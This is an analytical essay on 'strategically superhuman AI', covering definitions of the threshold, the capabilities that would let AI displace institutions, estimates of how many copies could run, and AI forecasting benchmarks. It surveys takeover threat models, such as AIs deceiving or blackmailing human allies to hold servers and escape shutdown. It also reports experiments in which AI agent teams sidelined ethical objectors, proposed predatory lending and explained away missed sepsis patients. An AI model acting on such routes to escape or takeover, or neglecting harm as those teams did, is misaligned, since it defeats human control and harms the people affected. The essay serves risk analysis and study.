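# Strategically superhuman AI and its capacity to disrupt the geopolitical and economic order

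## What is strategically superhuman AI?

A strategically superhuman AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that is better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action, the work of outstanding chief executives, generals and statesmen. Ben Weinstein-Raun (2025) proposed the term in *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, published in February 2025 on LessWrong, a forum whose topics include AI risk. He is a senior researcher at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how far people can control the most advanced AI models. He meant the term to mark the threshold of ability at which humanity would lose control of its own future to an AI. He argued that the usual milestones, "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence", don't specify which capabilities matter.

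The word "agent" has no settled meaning in computer science, a disagreement that *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces back to the 1970s. OpenAI describes agents as systems that accomplish tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic describes them as language models that direct their own steps and use of tools. Both definitions describe a system that acts without step-by-step instruction. A chatbot that writes a business plan on request is hardly an agent in this sense, but a system that also rents the servers, emails the suppliers and changes course when a supplier refuses is one. Lassiter and Bent treat agency as a matter of degree along five dimensions. The two most relevant to strategy are goal-directed behaviour and what they call temporal coherence, the ability to keep memory, context and intent consistent over time.

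Strategic action means pursuing long-term goals by gathering resources and by predicting and influencing other actors, who respond in turn. Suppose a woman sets out to build a company that makes batteries for power grids. In the first year she has a design but no money, so she has to convince investors that utilities will want her product in five years, which requires predicting what regulators, utilities and rival manufacturers will do. She hires people who know more chemistry than she does, delegates decisions to them, and works out which of them to trust. In the third year a competitor cuts its prices below cost. She can borrow money to match them, move to another market, or bring in two big customers as shareholders to give them a reason to stay, and her choice will affect what the competitor does next. Battery chemistry is hard, but unlike investors, employees and rivals, it doesn't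 change in response to being studied. A politician who forms a government out of five quarrelling parties faces a similar problem, with votes and ministries as the resources instead of money.

### What the definition requires

Weinstein-Raun breaks this capacity into component skills. An agent must model and predict the world accurately in some broad domain, especially where people and groups are concerned. It needs social skill, which he says includes persuasion, manipulation, delegation and coalition building. It must also plan and acquire resources over years, adjusting fluidly as the situation changes. The battery founder used all of these skills, often in the same meeting. Weinstein-Raun offers the list as a minimum for present conditions, because strategic skill depends on its setting and, like intelligence, is not a single capability.

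The comparison is with groups because any strategist has to compete with groups. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, an analysis from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) observes that the most powerful human actors have been countries, corporations and cultures equipped with technology, rather than unaided individuals. An AI that could out-think any living general might still lose to a general staff with satellites, archives and thousands of officers who check one another's work. A strategically superhuman AI must therefore be much more capable than the best human strategist. It could also be a group itself, since Carlsmith points out that non-human agents could form their own organisations, free of the human abilities and values that constrain today's companies.

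A strategically superhuman AI must also be able to act. Weinstein-Raun had to explain to one critic of the post, Ozzie Gooen, that the phrase does not mean an agent that is better than humans at strategic *reasoning*. Gooen's own interest was in reasoning, and *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* (Gooen, 2025) argued that people underrate the potential for software to take over high-level strategic analysis and judgment. A system that writes the battery founder a superb memo and then stops has reasoned well but has not acted. Strategic action includes the analysis and the rest of the job, such as getting the supplier to sign, or noticing in March that the plan made in January has failed.

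An AI's strategic power also depends on its situation. Weinstein-Raun focuses on "situated strategic power", which is what an agent can bring about given its skill, access, money, allies and constraints. An AI confined to a perfect simulation, with no way to affect the physical world, has none of this power, however capable it is. Capabilities matter to the danger insofar as they increase this power, and controls matter insofar as they limit it.

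Weinstein-Raun argues from this definition that AI will pose existential risks no sooner than the arrival of agents that merely match humans at strategy, and probably soon after. (An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential.) People who build such agents must either give them goals compatible with human interests or model their capabilities and enforce limits on them, more and more accurately as the capabilities grow. If someone creates an agent with neither safeguard, Weinstein-Raun would count humanity as having lost on that day, even if nothing visible happens. From then on, people would be "more like pawns than players". Writers on AI risk call the moment after which humans can no longer change the outcome a point of no return.

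He is especially afraid of attempts to build AI chief executives, generals and presidents, because those jobs most obviously require skill that rivals that of the best human strategists. But he thinks the same skill could arise in many settings, because it is useful for almost any task an agent might be given.

### AGI, superintelligence and the other thresholds

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, but definitions vary. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, describes it as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects this definition as not really general, because it uses humans as the standard and ignores physical tasks such as walking.

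The most exact version, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), sets the standard at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses a standard psychological theory of human abilities to define ten domains, each worth ten per cent of the score, and adapts the tests that psychologists give to people. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, scored 57 per cent overall and zero for storing new long-term memories. Planning and theory of mind (working out what other people believe and want) are two of the five items in a single domain, reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are not measuring specialised economic know-how or a superhuman aggregate of everyone's knowledge. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, notes that the approach also leaves out autonomous agency. A perfect score would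 therefore show that an AI has the cognitive abilities of a well-educated adult, but not that it could run a large company, since most educated adults could not.

An AI might also meet Weinstein-Raun's threshold without being AGI. He argues that it could be hopeless at physically solving a Rubik's cube, because it could pay or persuade a human to solve one. He is less sure about the order in which the milestones will arrive. A system better than every human at everything would by definition be better at strategy, but it would also need abilities irrelevant to strategy, which may be harder to build than the strategic ones. An intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI research and progress speeds itself up, might also fail to produce strategic skill. A very fast research loop would have to learn about humans almost entirely without interacting with live ones, and he thinks it conceivable,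 though not plausible, that nobody can reach superhuman strategy that way with realistic resources.

Superintelligence is a broader and more demanding standard. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2014 as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Those domains include strategy, but also many others that an AI would not need to master to take control of a company or a country. The word has since become less precise in public use. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order of 29 September 2026 that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so the phrase can now refer to any AI in American government documents. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that some agencies were still using the old name in December. This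 report uses the word in Bostrom's sense.

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy introduced the term "transformative AI" in 2016 for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term defines AI by its effects, and Carlsmith sees a difficulty with using it as a warning line. If AI disempowered all humans, that would certainly be a transformation, but it would be "the result, not the cause", and the result is what a forecaster wants to predict.

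Carlsmith's own concept, the most similar to Weinstein-Raun's, describes systems with three properties. *Advanced capability* means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that grant significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or business, military and political strategy. *Agentic planning* means making and carrying out plans to achieve objectives, using models of the world. *Strategic awareness* means that those models represent the effects of gaining or keeping power well enough for the system to answer a question like "what would happen if I had access to more computing power?" about as well as a human could. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, plans in this sense but has no strategic awareness, because it models only the game of Go.

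The two concepts differ in whom the AI must outperform and in which skills and opportunities it needs. Carlsmith requires an AI to outperform the best individual humans, not the best groups, and strategy is only one of the skills that can qualify it. An AI that was brilliant at science and understood power would count even if it were a mediocre negotiator. He also says that a planner need not have any particular opportunities to act, so a system that can only answer questions may qualify. Under Weinstein-Raun's definition, such a system would have very little standing unless its answers influenced people. Carlsmith deliberately set a low bar, preferring to include some systems that pose no great threat, and he doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger.

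Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, give a definition that does not require AI to be a clever strategist. They call an AI technology "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and no collective of humans could stop or reverse the change, even if everyone suddenly agreed to try. They name several capabilities that might be enough, including technological autonomy (outdoing the combined efforts of the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals), social acumen (the ability to manipulate nations into ceding control of their resources) and replication speed. A virus, for example, can kill a large animal by copying itself faster than the immune system responds, without being more intelligent than the animal.

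Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" is a lead large enough for one actor to secure its preferred outcomes against all others and keep doing so. The term describes an actor's position relative to its rivals, so the holder could be an AI, a company or a state. An AI that outperforms the best human groups does not automatically have such a lead. It could run a business better than any board and a campaign better than any party, and still lose if enough companies and governments combined against it, or if other AI agents were just as good.

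| Term | What it measures | Yardstick | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, as Hendrycks and colleagues define it | Cognitive skill across ten domains | One well-educated adult | Independent action, money, access |
| Superintelligence | Cognitive performance in virtually all domains | Humans | Whether the system can act on the world |
| Transformative AI | Size of the effect on the world | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Which abilities produce the effect |
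| Carlsmith's systems | Skill at power-granting tasks, with planning and strategic awareness | The best humans | Opportunities to act |
| Prepotent AI | Transformation that humans cannot stop | All of humanity in agreement | Whether the AI plans or has goals |
| Decisive strategic advantage | A lasting lead over all rivals | Every other actor | How the holder came by the lead |
| Strategically superhuman AI agent | Real-world strategic action, in the agent's actual situation | The best groups of humans | Dangers from AI that is no strategist |

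### Objections to the definition

One commenter on the post was puzzled about which humans AI should be compared with. As AI improves, the best groups of humans will use it and improve too. If the comparison is with AI-assisted humans, the standard keeps rising, and AI might become arbitrarily powerful without ever exceeding it. If the comparison is with humans in ordinary conditions, an agent could exceed the standard and still be weaker than people with good AI tools, and then it is hard to see why humanity would have lost.

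Weinstein-Raun accepted that the bar moves but did not consider this a flaw, because human strategic capacity changes anyway. Crowdfunding, for example, let people coordinate in new ways. The commenter then asked whether the obvious solution was to keep raising the bar ahead of the machines. Weinstein-Raun agreed that this was possible in principle but did not put his main hope in it, because AI systems could adopt most of the same aids (the "strategy-stealing" idea, that others with similar AI can copy any strategy open to one actor). He considered brain-computer interfaces and genetic enhancement exceptions.

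A relative standard seems right, since the question is who would win, but it leaves a boundary problem that neither of them raised. Carlsmith counts an organisation as human if humans are a central part of it. Suppose the battery company wins its market with twenty employees and ten thousand AI agents, and the employees mostly approve what the agents propose. Observers will disagree about whether this is the best group of humans in the industry or an AI whose decisions twenty people sign, and so about whether AI has become strategically superhuman.

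Gooen objected with the example of a small agent on his laptop that has neither compatible goals nor enforced limits. He gives it little money and it achieves little, so presumably humanity has not lost. He suspected a hidden assumption that an AI with good strategy would quickly dominate all human efforts. He expected its early advantage to be modest, because people would have other AI tools. Weinstein-Raun replied that the example fell outside the definition, since an agent is strategically superhuman only if it has the resources to take action that rivals the most capable human groups, and that nobody needs to model or limit systems that are plainly far worse at strategy than people are. Gooen remained unconvinced. He guessed that even the most strategically capable groups are not very powerful without a lot of resources, though he granted that a superhuman strategist with about $10 billion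 "could do a fair bit of damage".

Weinstein-Raun concedes that the term is as vague as those it replaces. He would like to make it more precise, but thinks it is at least "closer to the heart of the problem". *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level intelligence" fails as a theoretical definition because humans differ enormously, nobody has agreed on the set of tasks, and the comparison fixes no budget of resources. Using "the best groups of humans" as the standard raises the same problems. A central bank, a guerrilla army and a supermarket chain may each be the best at what they do, and there is no obvious way to rank them. The definition gives the agent whatever resources it actually has, but does not specify how much the human groups have. It does suggest testing whether an AI can hold a coalition together or recover from a failed plan, and giving less weight to its marks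 in mathematics.

### Is the central claim true by definition?

The reply to Gooen saves the definition but raises a problem that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) also ran into, as he describes in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. Asked what intelligence is, Patel answered that it is the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. By that standard, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel's definition conflated intelligence with power, which in the real world comes largely from the authority and trust that get many people to collaborate. On this account, Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate. One commenter answered that an AI could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's social intuition and run as thousands of cooperating copies, so one system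 would have abilities that human societies spread over many people. That may be true, but it is a prediction about what such an AI could do, and the definition does not establish it.

"Strategically superhuman" is similarly ambiguous. It could describe skill, meaning that the agent would do better than the best human groups given the same money, access and allies, or situated power, meaning that it does better with what it has now. Weinstein-Raun means the latter. The same software can therefore be harmless on a disconnected laptop and strategically superhuman when running a conglomerate. An AI can also become strategically superhuman without any change to the model, because somebody gave it a bank account and a staff. Critch and Krueger accept the same consequence for prepotence. If a system becomes prepotent after its release, they count that moment as the deployment of a prepotent AI.

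If the central claim is about situated power, part of it is true by definition. An agent that already does better in the real world than the strongest human groups, has aims that conflict with theirs, and can't be limited by anyone is a threat to those groups. Carlsmith's argument treats the steps to such an outcome separately. He put the chance that his three-property systems would be possible and affordable by 2070 at about 65 per cent, but his overall estimate of existential catastrophe by that date was only about 5 per cent (he raised it to more than 10 per cent in 2022). The gap comes from further premises, for instance that people will deploy such systems, that some of them will seek power in harmful ways, and that this will grow until it disempowers nearly everyone. A definition that includes resources and success takes some of those premises for granted.

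Other parts of the claim remain open to evidence. The "no sooner" half is more doubtful. If Critch and Krueger are right about replication speed, an AI could bring disaster without being especially good at strategy. People with dangerous aims could also plan the strategy themselves and use an AI for the science. Finally, an AI could be better than each of the best groups individually without being better than all of them combined.

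"Soon after" depends on how fast an agent can turn skill into resources. Acquiring resources is one of the skills on Weinstein-Raun's list, so an agent that is poor today need not stay poor if it can reach the outside world. The battery founder also began with a design and no money. How quickly an AI could gain resources as she did, and how much further it could go against rivals with their own AI, depends on markets, institutions and people.

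## Which capabilities would let an AI displace existing institutions?

In the best-known list, from 2014, Bostrom named six "cognitive superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world: intelligence amplification (improving AI systems, including itself), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to his chapter, a skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation.

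Weinstein-Raun requires only that an agent outperform the best human groups. The three skills he lists (predicting people and groups, social skill, and planning and gathering resources over years) cover roughly what Bostrom calls strategizing and social manipulation, plus some economic productivity. He leaves out hacking, science and AI research.

### What each capability would obtain

Hacking could give an AI computing power, money, and control of infrastructure or military robots. It would strain banks and property registries in particular, because ownership of most valuable things is now recorded in databases. Technology research could yield weapons and surveillance systems. This would strain deterrence between states, which depends on each side knowing roughly what the other can build. An economically productive AI would earn money to spend on influence, services and hardware. Firms with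 human staff would struggle to match its prices, and governments that rely on taxing wages would lose revenue.

Intelligence amplification is different because it can supply the other capabilities. An AI that was very good at AI research but had poor social skills could improve them itself. *Counting AGIs*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that thousands to tens of thousands of human researchers are behind recent AI progress, and predicts that a similar number of human-level AI workers would speed it up substantially. It also gives reasons why runaway improvement might not follow, such as an unexpected plateau at around the human level. Organizations that test AI models would have trouble first, because test results from March would be of little use for judging a system that had rebuilt itself by June.

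An AI can use social manipulation to recruit human support. This threatens any procedure whose safeguard is a person's consent, such as an election, a jury trial, or a rule that an engineer must approve a confined system's access to the internet. Weinstein-Raun also counts delegation and coalition building as social skills, and these can work through honest bargains. An agent good at them could build something like a company or a political party, and existing companies and parties would have to compete with it for people.

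Strategizing, in Bostrom's sense, means achieving distant goals and overcoming intelligent opposition, which is the job of boards, cabinets and general staffs. It depends mainly on Weinstein-Raun's other two skills, prediction and long-term planning. Better prediction would let an agent act before its rivals, a serious problem for financial markets and intelligence agencies, where whoever knows first gets the rewards. Elected governments would be most vulnerable to planning over years, because ministers change and an agent with a stable goal can wait for one who is easier to deal with.

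### What money and persuasion can replace

Weinstein-Raun's list is short because an agent can use other people's skills in place of its own. As with the Rubik's cube, it could pay or persuade people to do laboratory work, give legal advice, drive a lorry and probably hack. If he is right, limiting an AI's skill at chemistry does little good when it can hire a chemist. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* concludes that any scheme for controlling an agent must identify and limit every set of capabilities that would be enough for it to escape.

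In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky answered the objection that people could simply switch off the servers. He suggested that AIs could try to avoid this by recruiting human allies through deception, blackmail, or sincere promises of better treatment once the AIs were in charge. The allies would rent servers and buy land. Because the site would officially be human property, the authorities could find it very hard to detect the danger. An AI might not need allies at first, since it could pose as a human customer and rent servers remotely.

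Hiring a chemist takes money, though, and persuading one takes some standing with the chemist. An agent with neither has to use its own abilities to earn or steal its first resources. It also has to judge the work it pays for. The battery founder could hire people who knew more chemistry than she did because she could eventually tell which ones were good. Otherwise, more money would have bought her more bad advice. Human shareholders partly escape this problem, since they can own a company without understanding its business, but they have courts to enforce their claims against a dishonest manager. An AI could sign a contract and wire the money, as Karnofsky points out, but it would need a human or a company to sue on its behalf.

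Money can buy only some authority. A bribed minister has real powers, but may lose them along with the office if the bribe becomes public. Secrecy gets harder to buy as more people get involved, because any of them could talk. Money also can't do much to speed up a drug trial or the construction of a factory, although better planning may shorten both.

The most important gap is the ability to act without people. An AI that relies on people for physical work is exposed to strikes, arrests and changes of heart. Weinstein-Raun expects this dependence to last only until somebody has built "replacement actuators", machines that do the physical work, and he thinks humans would then probably be left without the resources they need to survive. Bostrom thought dependence on people would be a weak constraint even before then, because a superintelligence could probably complete its secret preparations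 with one pliable accomplice. But the AI he describes is far ahead of every human scientist, and has the accomplice assemble a technology that makes further accomplices unnecessary. A strategically superhuman AI without that scientific lead would need many people for a long time.

Substitution therefore works well for an agent that already has money, judgement about people, and someone to hold property in its name. These are close to the skills on Weinstein-Raun's list, which supports the list. Substitution is weaker as an argument that the other capabilities don't matter, because an agent without money may use them to get started.

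### Skill and the advantages of software

An AI could also outdo a human institution without being a better strategist than its members. Software can run day and night, and its owner can copy it in minutes, while a person takes two decades to raise and train. Copies could, in principle, share what they have learned by transferring files. They might also all have the same goal, whereas the members of a human organisation have goals that differ. Bostrom called a group of identical programs with a common goal a "copy clan".

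These advantages are easy to confuse with skill. A million copies of a mediocre negotiator can hold a million conversations at once, which is useful to a bank or a political campaign, but each conversation goes no better than before. Copies may also make the same mistakes, and a trick that fools one copy will probably fool the rest. Officers on a general staff, by contrast, catch one another's errors partly because they have had different careers.

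Speed gives an AI less of an advantage when it has to wait for slower systems or people. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects powerful AI to absorb information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, but adds that the physical world or other software may respond too slowly for it to use all of that speed. Similarly, an agent could prepare for a negotiation by simulating it a thousand times overnight, but still have to wait three weeks for the other side's lawyers to reply.

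Shared memory may be the most underrated of these advantages. Bostrom argued that a slight improvement in general mental ability let humans pass on culture and so dominate the planet. In the comments on *Superintelligence 8*, the reading group's host doubted this and asked why the key should be general intelligence rather than specific improvements in storing and communicating information. If the host was right, a population of fairly ordinary AI workers that never forgot a lesson and passed it on at once could become powerful without any member being brilliant. Software need not lose knowledge the way a company does when its best salesperson retires.

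### How many copies could run?

Karnofsky's essay also makes the standard argument that AIs of merely human ability could threaten civilisation if there were enough of them and they worked together. Much of the earlier literature had imagined a single AI vastly more intelligent than people.

He assumed that, in about 2036, somebody trains a single system able to do more or less any intellectual task that a person could do remotely from a computer. He took his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates AI's computing needs partly by comparison with the human brain. The unit is the FLOP, one basic arithmetic operation. Training the system takes 10^30 FLOP, and running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second. The calculation is then short:

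10^30 FLOP ÷ 10^14 FLOP per second = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years.

The computation used to create the system could therefore run about 300 million copies of it for a year. Karnofsky compared this with the world's working-age population, about 5 billion people, and with the American armed forces, which the copies would outnumber by more than a hundred to one. He expected the number of copies to grow as they earned money to rent more hardware and found ways to use it more efficiently.

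Karnofsky's estimate depends on several assumptions. His training figure is about ten times Cotra's central estimate of what would be available in 2036, and his figure for the compute needed to run each copy is about a tenth of her central estimate. With her central figure for running a copy, the same training run would support only 30 million copies. Karnofsky notes that using her central assumptions throughout would raise the total but push the date back. He also assumes that the owner can use all the training hardware to run copies, and that chips run a model as efficiently as they train one.

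The calculation can be redone with published estimates for 2025 models. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 2,000 times smaller than Karnofsky's figure. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (October 2025) estimates that GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token (a word or a piece of one). Epoch AI converts a day's human work into tokens in two ways. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens. But on software tasks that take human programmers an hour, GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day.

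| | Karnofsky's assumptions | Redone, by thinking speed | Redone, by software tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | 10^30 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Cost of running | 10^14 FLOP per second | 100–600 billion FLOP per token | 100–600 billion FLOP per token |
| Tokens in a day's work | not used | 240,000 | 0.8–8 million |
| Result | 300 million copies for a year | 14–83 million work-years | 0.4–25 million work-years |

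The last two columns assume 250 working days a year. Karnofsky's copies run continuously, so on the same basis his 300 million would be about 1.3 billion work-years, at least fifteen times the highest of the new figures. The true gap is probably wider, because Epoch AI assumes that chips running a model achieve only 5 to 30 per cent of their theoretical capacity, and training usually achieves more. The new figures also combine one company's training run with another company's running costs, so they are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

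The gap may not last. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, training computation would reach 10^30 FLOP a little under five years after Grok 4's release in July 2025, several years ahead of Karnofsky's date.

Training hardware may be the wrong thing to count, since companies now have large fleets of chips for serving customers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's serving fleet could perform about 10^25 FLOP a day, enough to match the whole Grok 4 training run in 50 days. Its central estimate was that the fleet could supply about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 400,000 to 300 million. In an October 2026 report on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, Jason Li estimated that the memory shipped worldwide through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once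 using leading models, or billions using efficient open ones. He counted memory because a running agent's model and current work must fit in the chips' memory. Even 171 million is only about half the population that Karnofsky assigned to one owner.

None of these figures shows that AI could do the jobs of that many people. Epoch AI's 7 million are equivalent to human workers only on tasks that GPT-5 could already do. Epoch AI also observes that the world's working population is about a hundred times larger, so 7 million extra workers would be too few to cause explosive growth. They would matter much more if they were concentrated on AI research, since the leading AI companies together employed only around 10,000 people.

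A smaller number of fast copies might have a similar effect. The *Compute Forecast* for the 2025 scenario AI 2027 projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6 per cent of its computing power. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls his conclusion plausible but questions whether it needs such huge numbers. That doubt seems right for some routes to power, since a few thousand copies could run a bank or a party headquarters, but replacing a national workforce would take millions.

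### What happens when copies work in teams

Karnofsky assumes that the AIs coordinate but says little about how, apart from suggesting that they could open email accounts and write to each other. In 2026 two groups of researchers built AI teams of roughly this kind and watched what they did.

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) simulated a consultancy whose managers, specialists and interns were AI agents communicating by email. They based its ten assignments on conduct for which American federal agencies had penalised real companies. In one, a regional bank wanted more profit from consumer lending. A single agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 declined to target the most profitable customers, saying this would be predatory lending, and proposed financial health programmes. A team of agents running the same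 model proposed to identify customers in low-income postcodes and offer them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing. On scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35.

Shen and colleagues found part of the reason in the emails. Agents ignored messages from other agents that had raised ethical concerns, or left those agents out of later conversations. The objectors ran on the same model as the others, but the final proposal went ahead without them. Outright refusals by single agents accounted for only about 22 per cent of the difference in ethics scores. The rest of the difference remained when the researchers compared only proposals that did what the client had asked.

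In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared the compromises that a single AI agent and a team of agents chose on one task whose requirements conflicted. The team had a manager and eight programmers, all running the same model as the single agent. The task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of them at $4,000 each would cost $108,000, more than the total budget of $100,000.

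With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and only about 5 for the much older Opus 4.1. But greater capability did not always widen the gap. On the task of recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all, 3 points.

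Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap between single agents and teams to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a crowd to leave a problem to somebody else. A programmer agent responsible for one module often never ran the complete program on real data. When agents in teams saw that patients were being missed, they were less likely than single agents to fix the fault, and sometimes explained it away or treated it as another agent's job. In the sepsis task, three behaviours (testing the whole program, discovering harm and trying to fix it) statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. The evidence was weaker in the news task, where these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

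Having the agents review one another's work or giving them a group chat did not reliably help. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and put one programmer in charge of meeting it, with authority to change anyone's code. This brought teams back to roughly the single agent's standard on nearly every model.

The experiments count against the idea that copies of one model will automatically act as one. These agents had the same training, but each had its own role and its own record of the conversation, and they could share information only through messages and files. This makes them very different from Bostrom's copy clan. A conspiracy of such copies might well fail in the ways human conspiracies do, for example because no member was responsible for keeping it secret.

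This offers little reassurance. The teams neglected safety and ethics while their business results improved. In the software tasks, that improvement is little evidence of competence, because the researchers designed the tasks so that a gain on one goal meant a loss on the other. The best remedy also took little effort, and it would presumably work for other goals that no one in particular is responsible for. An agent skilled at delegation would think of it. The results also may not hold for every model. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's Claude models, and Shen and colleagues found smaller gaps in Opus 4.5 and in models from another company.

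### Is strategic skill necessary?

Weinstein-Raun claims that existential risks from AI will come no sooner than strategically human-level agents, which implies that other capabilities are not enough. One possible counterexample is an AI that knows nothing about people but designs a decisive weapon. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) lists inventions that some experts expect from advanced AI, including missile defences that would undermine nuclear deterrence and cyberattacks that could completely disable an enemy's ability to retaliate. A narrow research system might find the crucial design, and a government could then build and use the weapon.

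After an AI designs a decisive weapon, somebody still has to build it, test it, keep it secret and decide what to demand from the other side before the lead disappears. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years and did not turn them into lasting control of the world. Using a decisive weapon therefore takes strategy, but generals and ministers could provide it, so the AI that designed the weapon could overturn the balance of power without being an agent. Most of humanity might then lose control to a few people rather than to an AI. An engineered disease is a harder case for Weinstein-Raun, because someone careless or malicious could release one with hardly any strategy, and the damage might be permanent.

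The other counterexample involves no strategist. Amadori and colleagues describe a path on which people gradually cede control as AI systems replace them across economic, political and social life. Each decision along the way can be small and sensible. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that an hour's debugging cost $50 to $100 when a software engineer did it and $1 to $10 when GPT-5 did. That difference is enough to persuade managers at many firms, each deciding separately. The combined effect can be enormous even if the AI systems plan nothing and are unaware of one another. Shen's consultancy is a small example of a group producing a result that its members would have rejected if working alone.

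Both cases seem to me to defeat the claim that disruption requires strategically superhuman AI.

It is an open question whether an AI without strategic skill could hold on to power once people began to resist. Commenters on *Superintelligence 8* debated an AI that could only trade shares, but did so well enough to gather a large part of the world's wealth. One replied that the world would sooner close the stock markets permanently, and make buyers sign on paper at the trading floor, than tolerate such dominance by a single actor. An AI that could only trade would have no way to respond, whereas one with strategic skill would have foreseen the closure and spent some of its money on winning allies in the legislature.

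## How well do today's systems predict events and persuade people?

Weinstein-Raun's list of strategic skills includes predicting what people and groups will do, and persuading them. Researchers can measure part of the first skill by asking an AI how likely an event is and waiting to see what happens, and part of the second by asking people for their opinion before and after they talk to an AI. By late 2026, the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as the best humans on short-term questions, and AI had beaten expert human persuaders in text conversations with strangers.

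Neither result quite refutes the prediction by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They reasoned that chance limits how well anyone can do at these tasks, and that skilled humans are already close to that limit. The blogger Scott Alexander quoted them in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, and called forecasting a great test case. If AI reaches the top human level and stops, other skills may have a similar ceiling.

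### How to score a forecast

The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a coalition government an 80 per cent chance of surviving the year. If it survives, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it falls, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. Squaring the difference discourages false confidence. If 80 per cent of such coalitions survive, a forecaster who says 80 per cent every time averages 0.16, while one who says 100 per cent averages 0.20.

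Forecasters who answered different questions are hard to compare, because a good score may only mean that the questions were easy. ForecastBench, a public benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tries to correct for difficulty. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a proven record of unusually accurate probability forecasts of world events. All its questions are about the future, so no model can have learned the answers in training, as Epoch AI points out.

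Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. The other half are "market questions", which come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and forecasters see the platform's probability for each one. The institute converts the adjusted Brier scores into an index on which always answering 50 per cent scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

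### Have AI forecasters caught up?

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. It was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI had done before. The institute considered this significant because market questions often require judgement about one-off events, whereas looking up a lot of data helps with dataset questions.

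Systems and humans that are "statistically indistinguishable" may still differ in accuracy. For Cassi, the institute's test gave a p-value of 0.41, so a gap as large as the observed one would be common even if Cassi and the humans were equally accurate. The p-values for xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16, which makes a real human lead more plausible. The institute noted that many of the confidence intervals overlapped substantially, and that the results were more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

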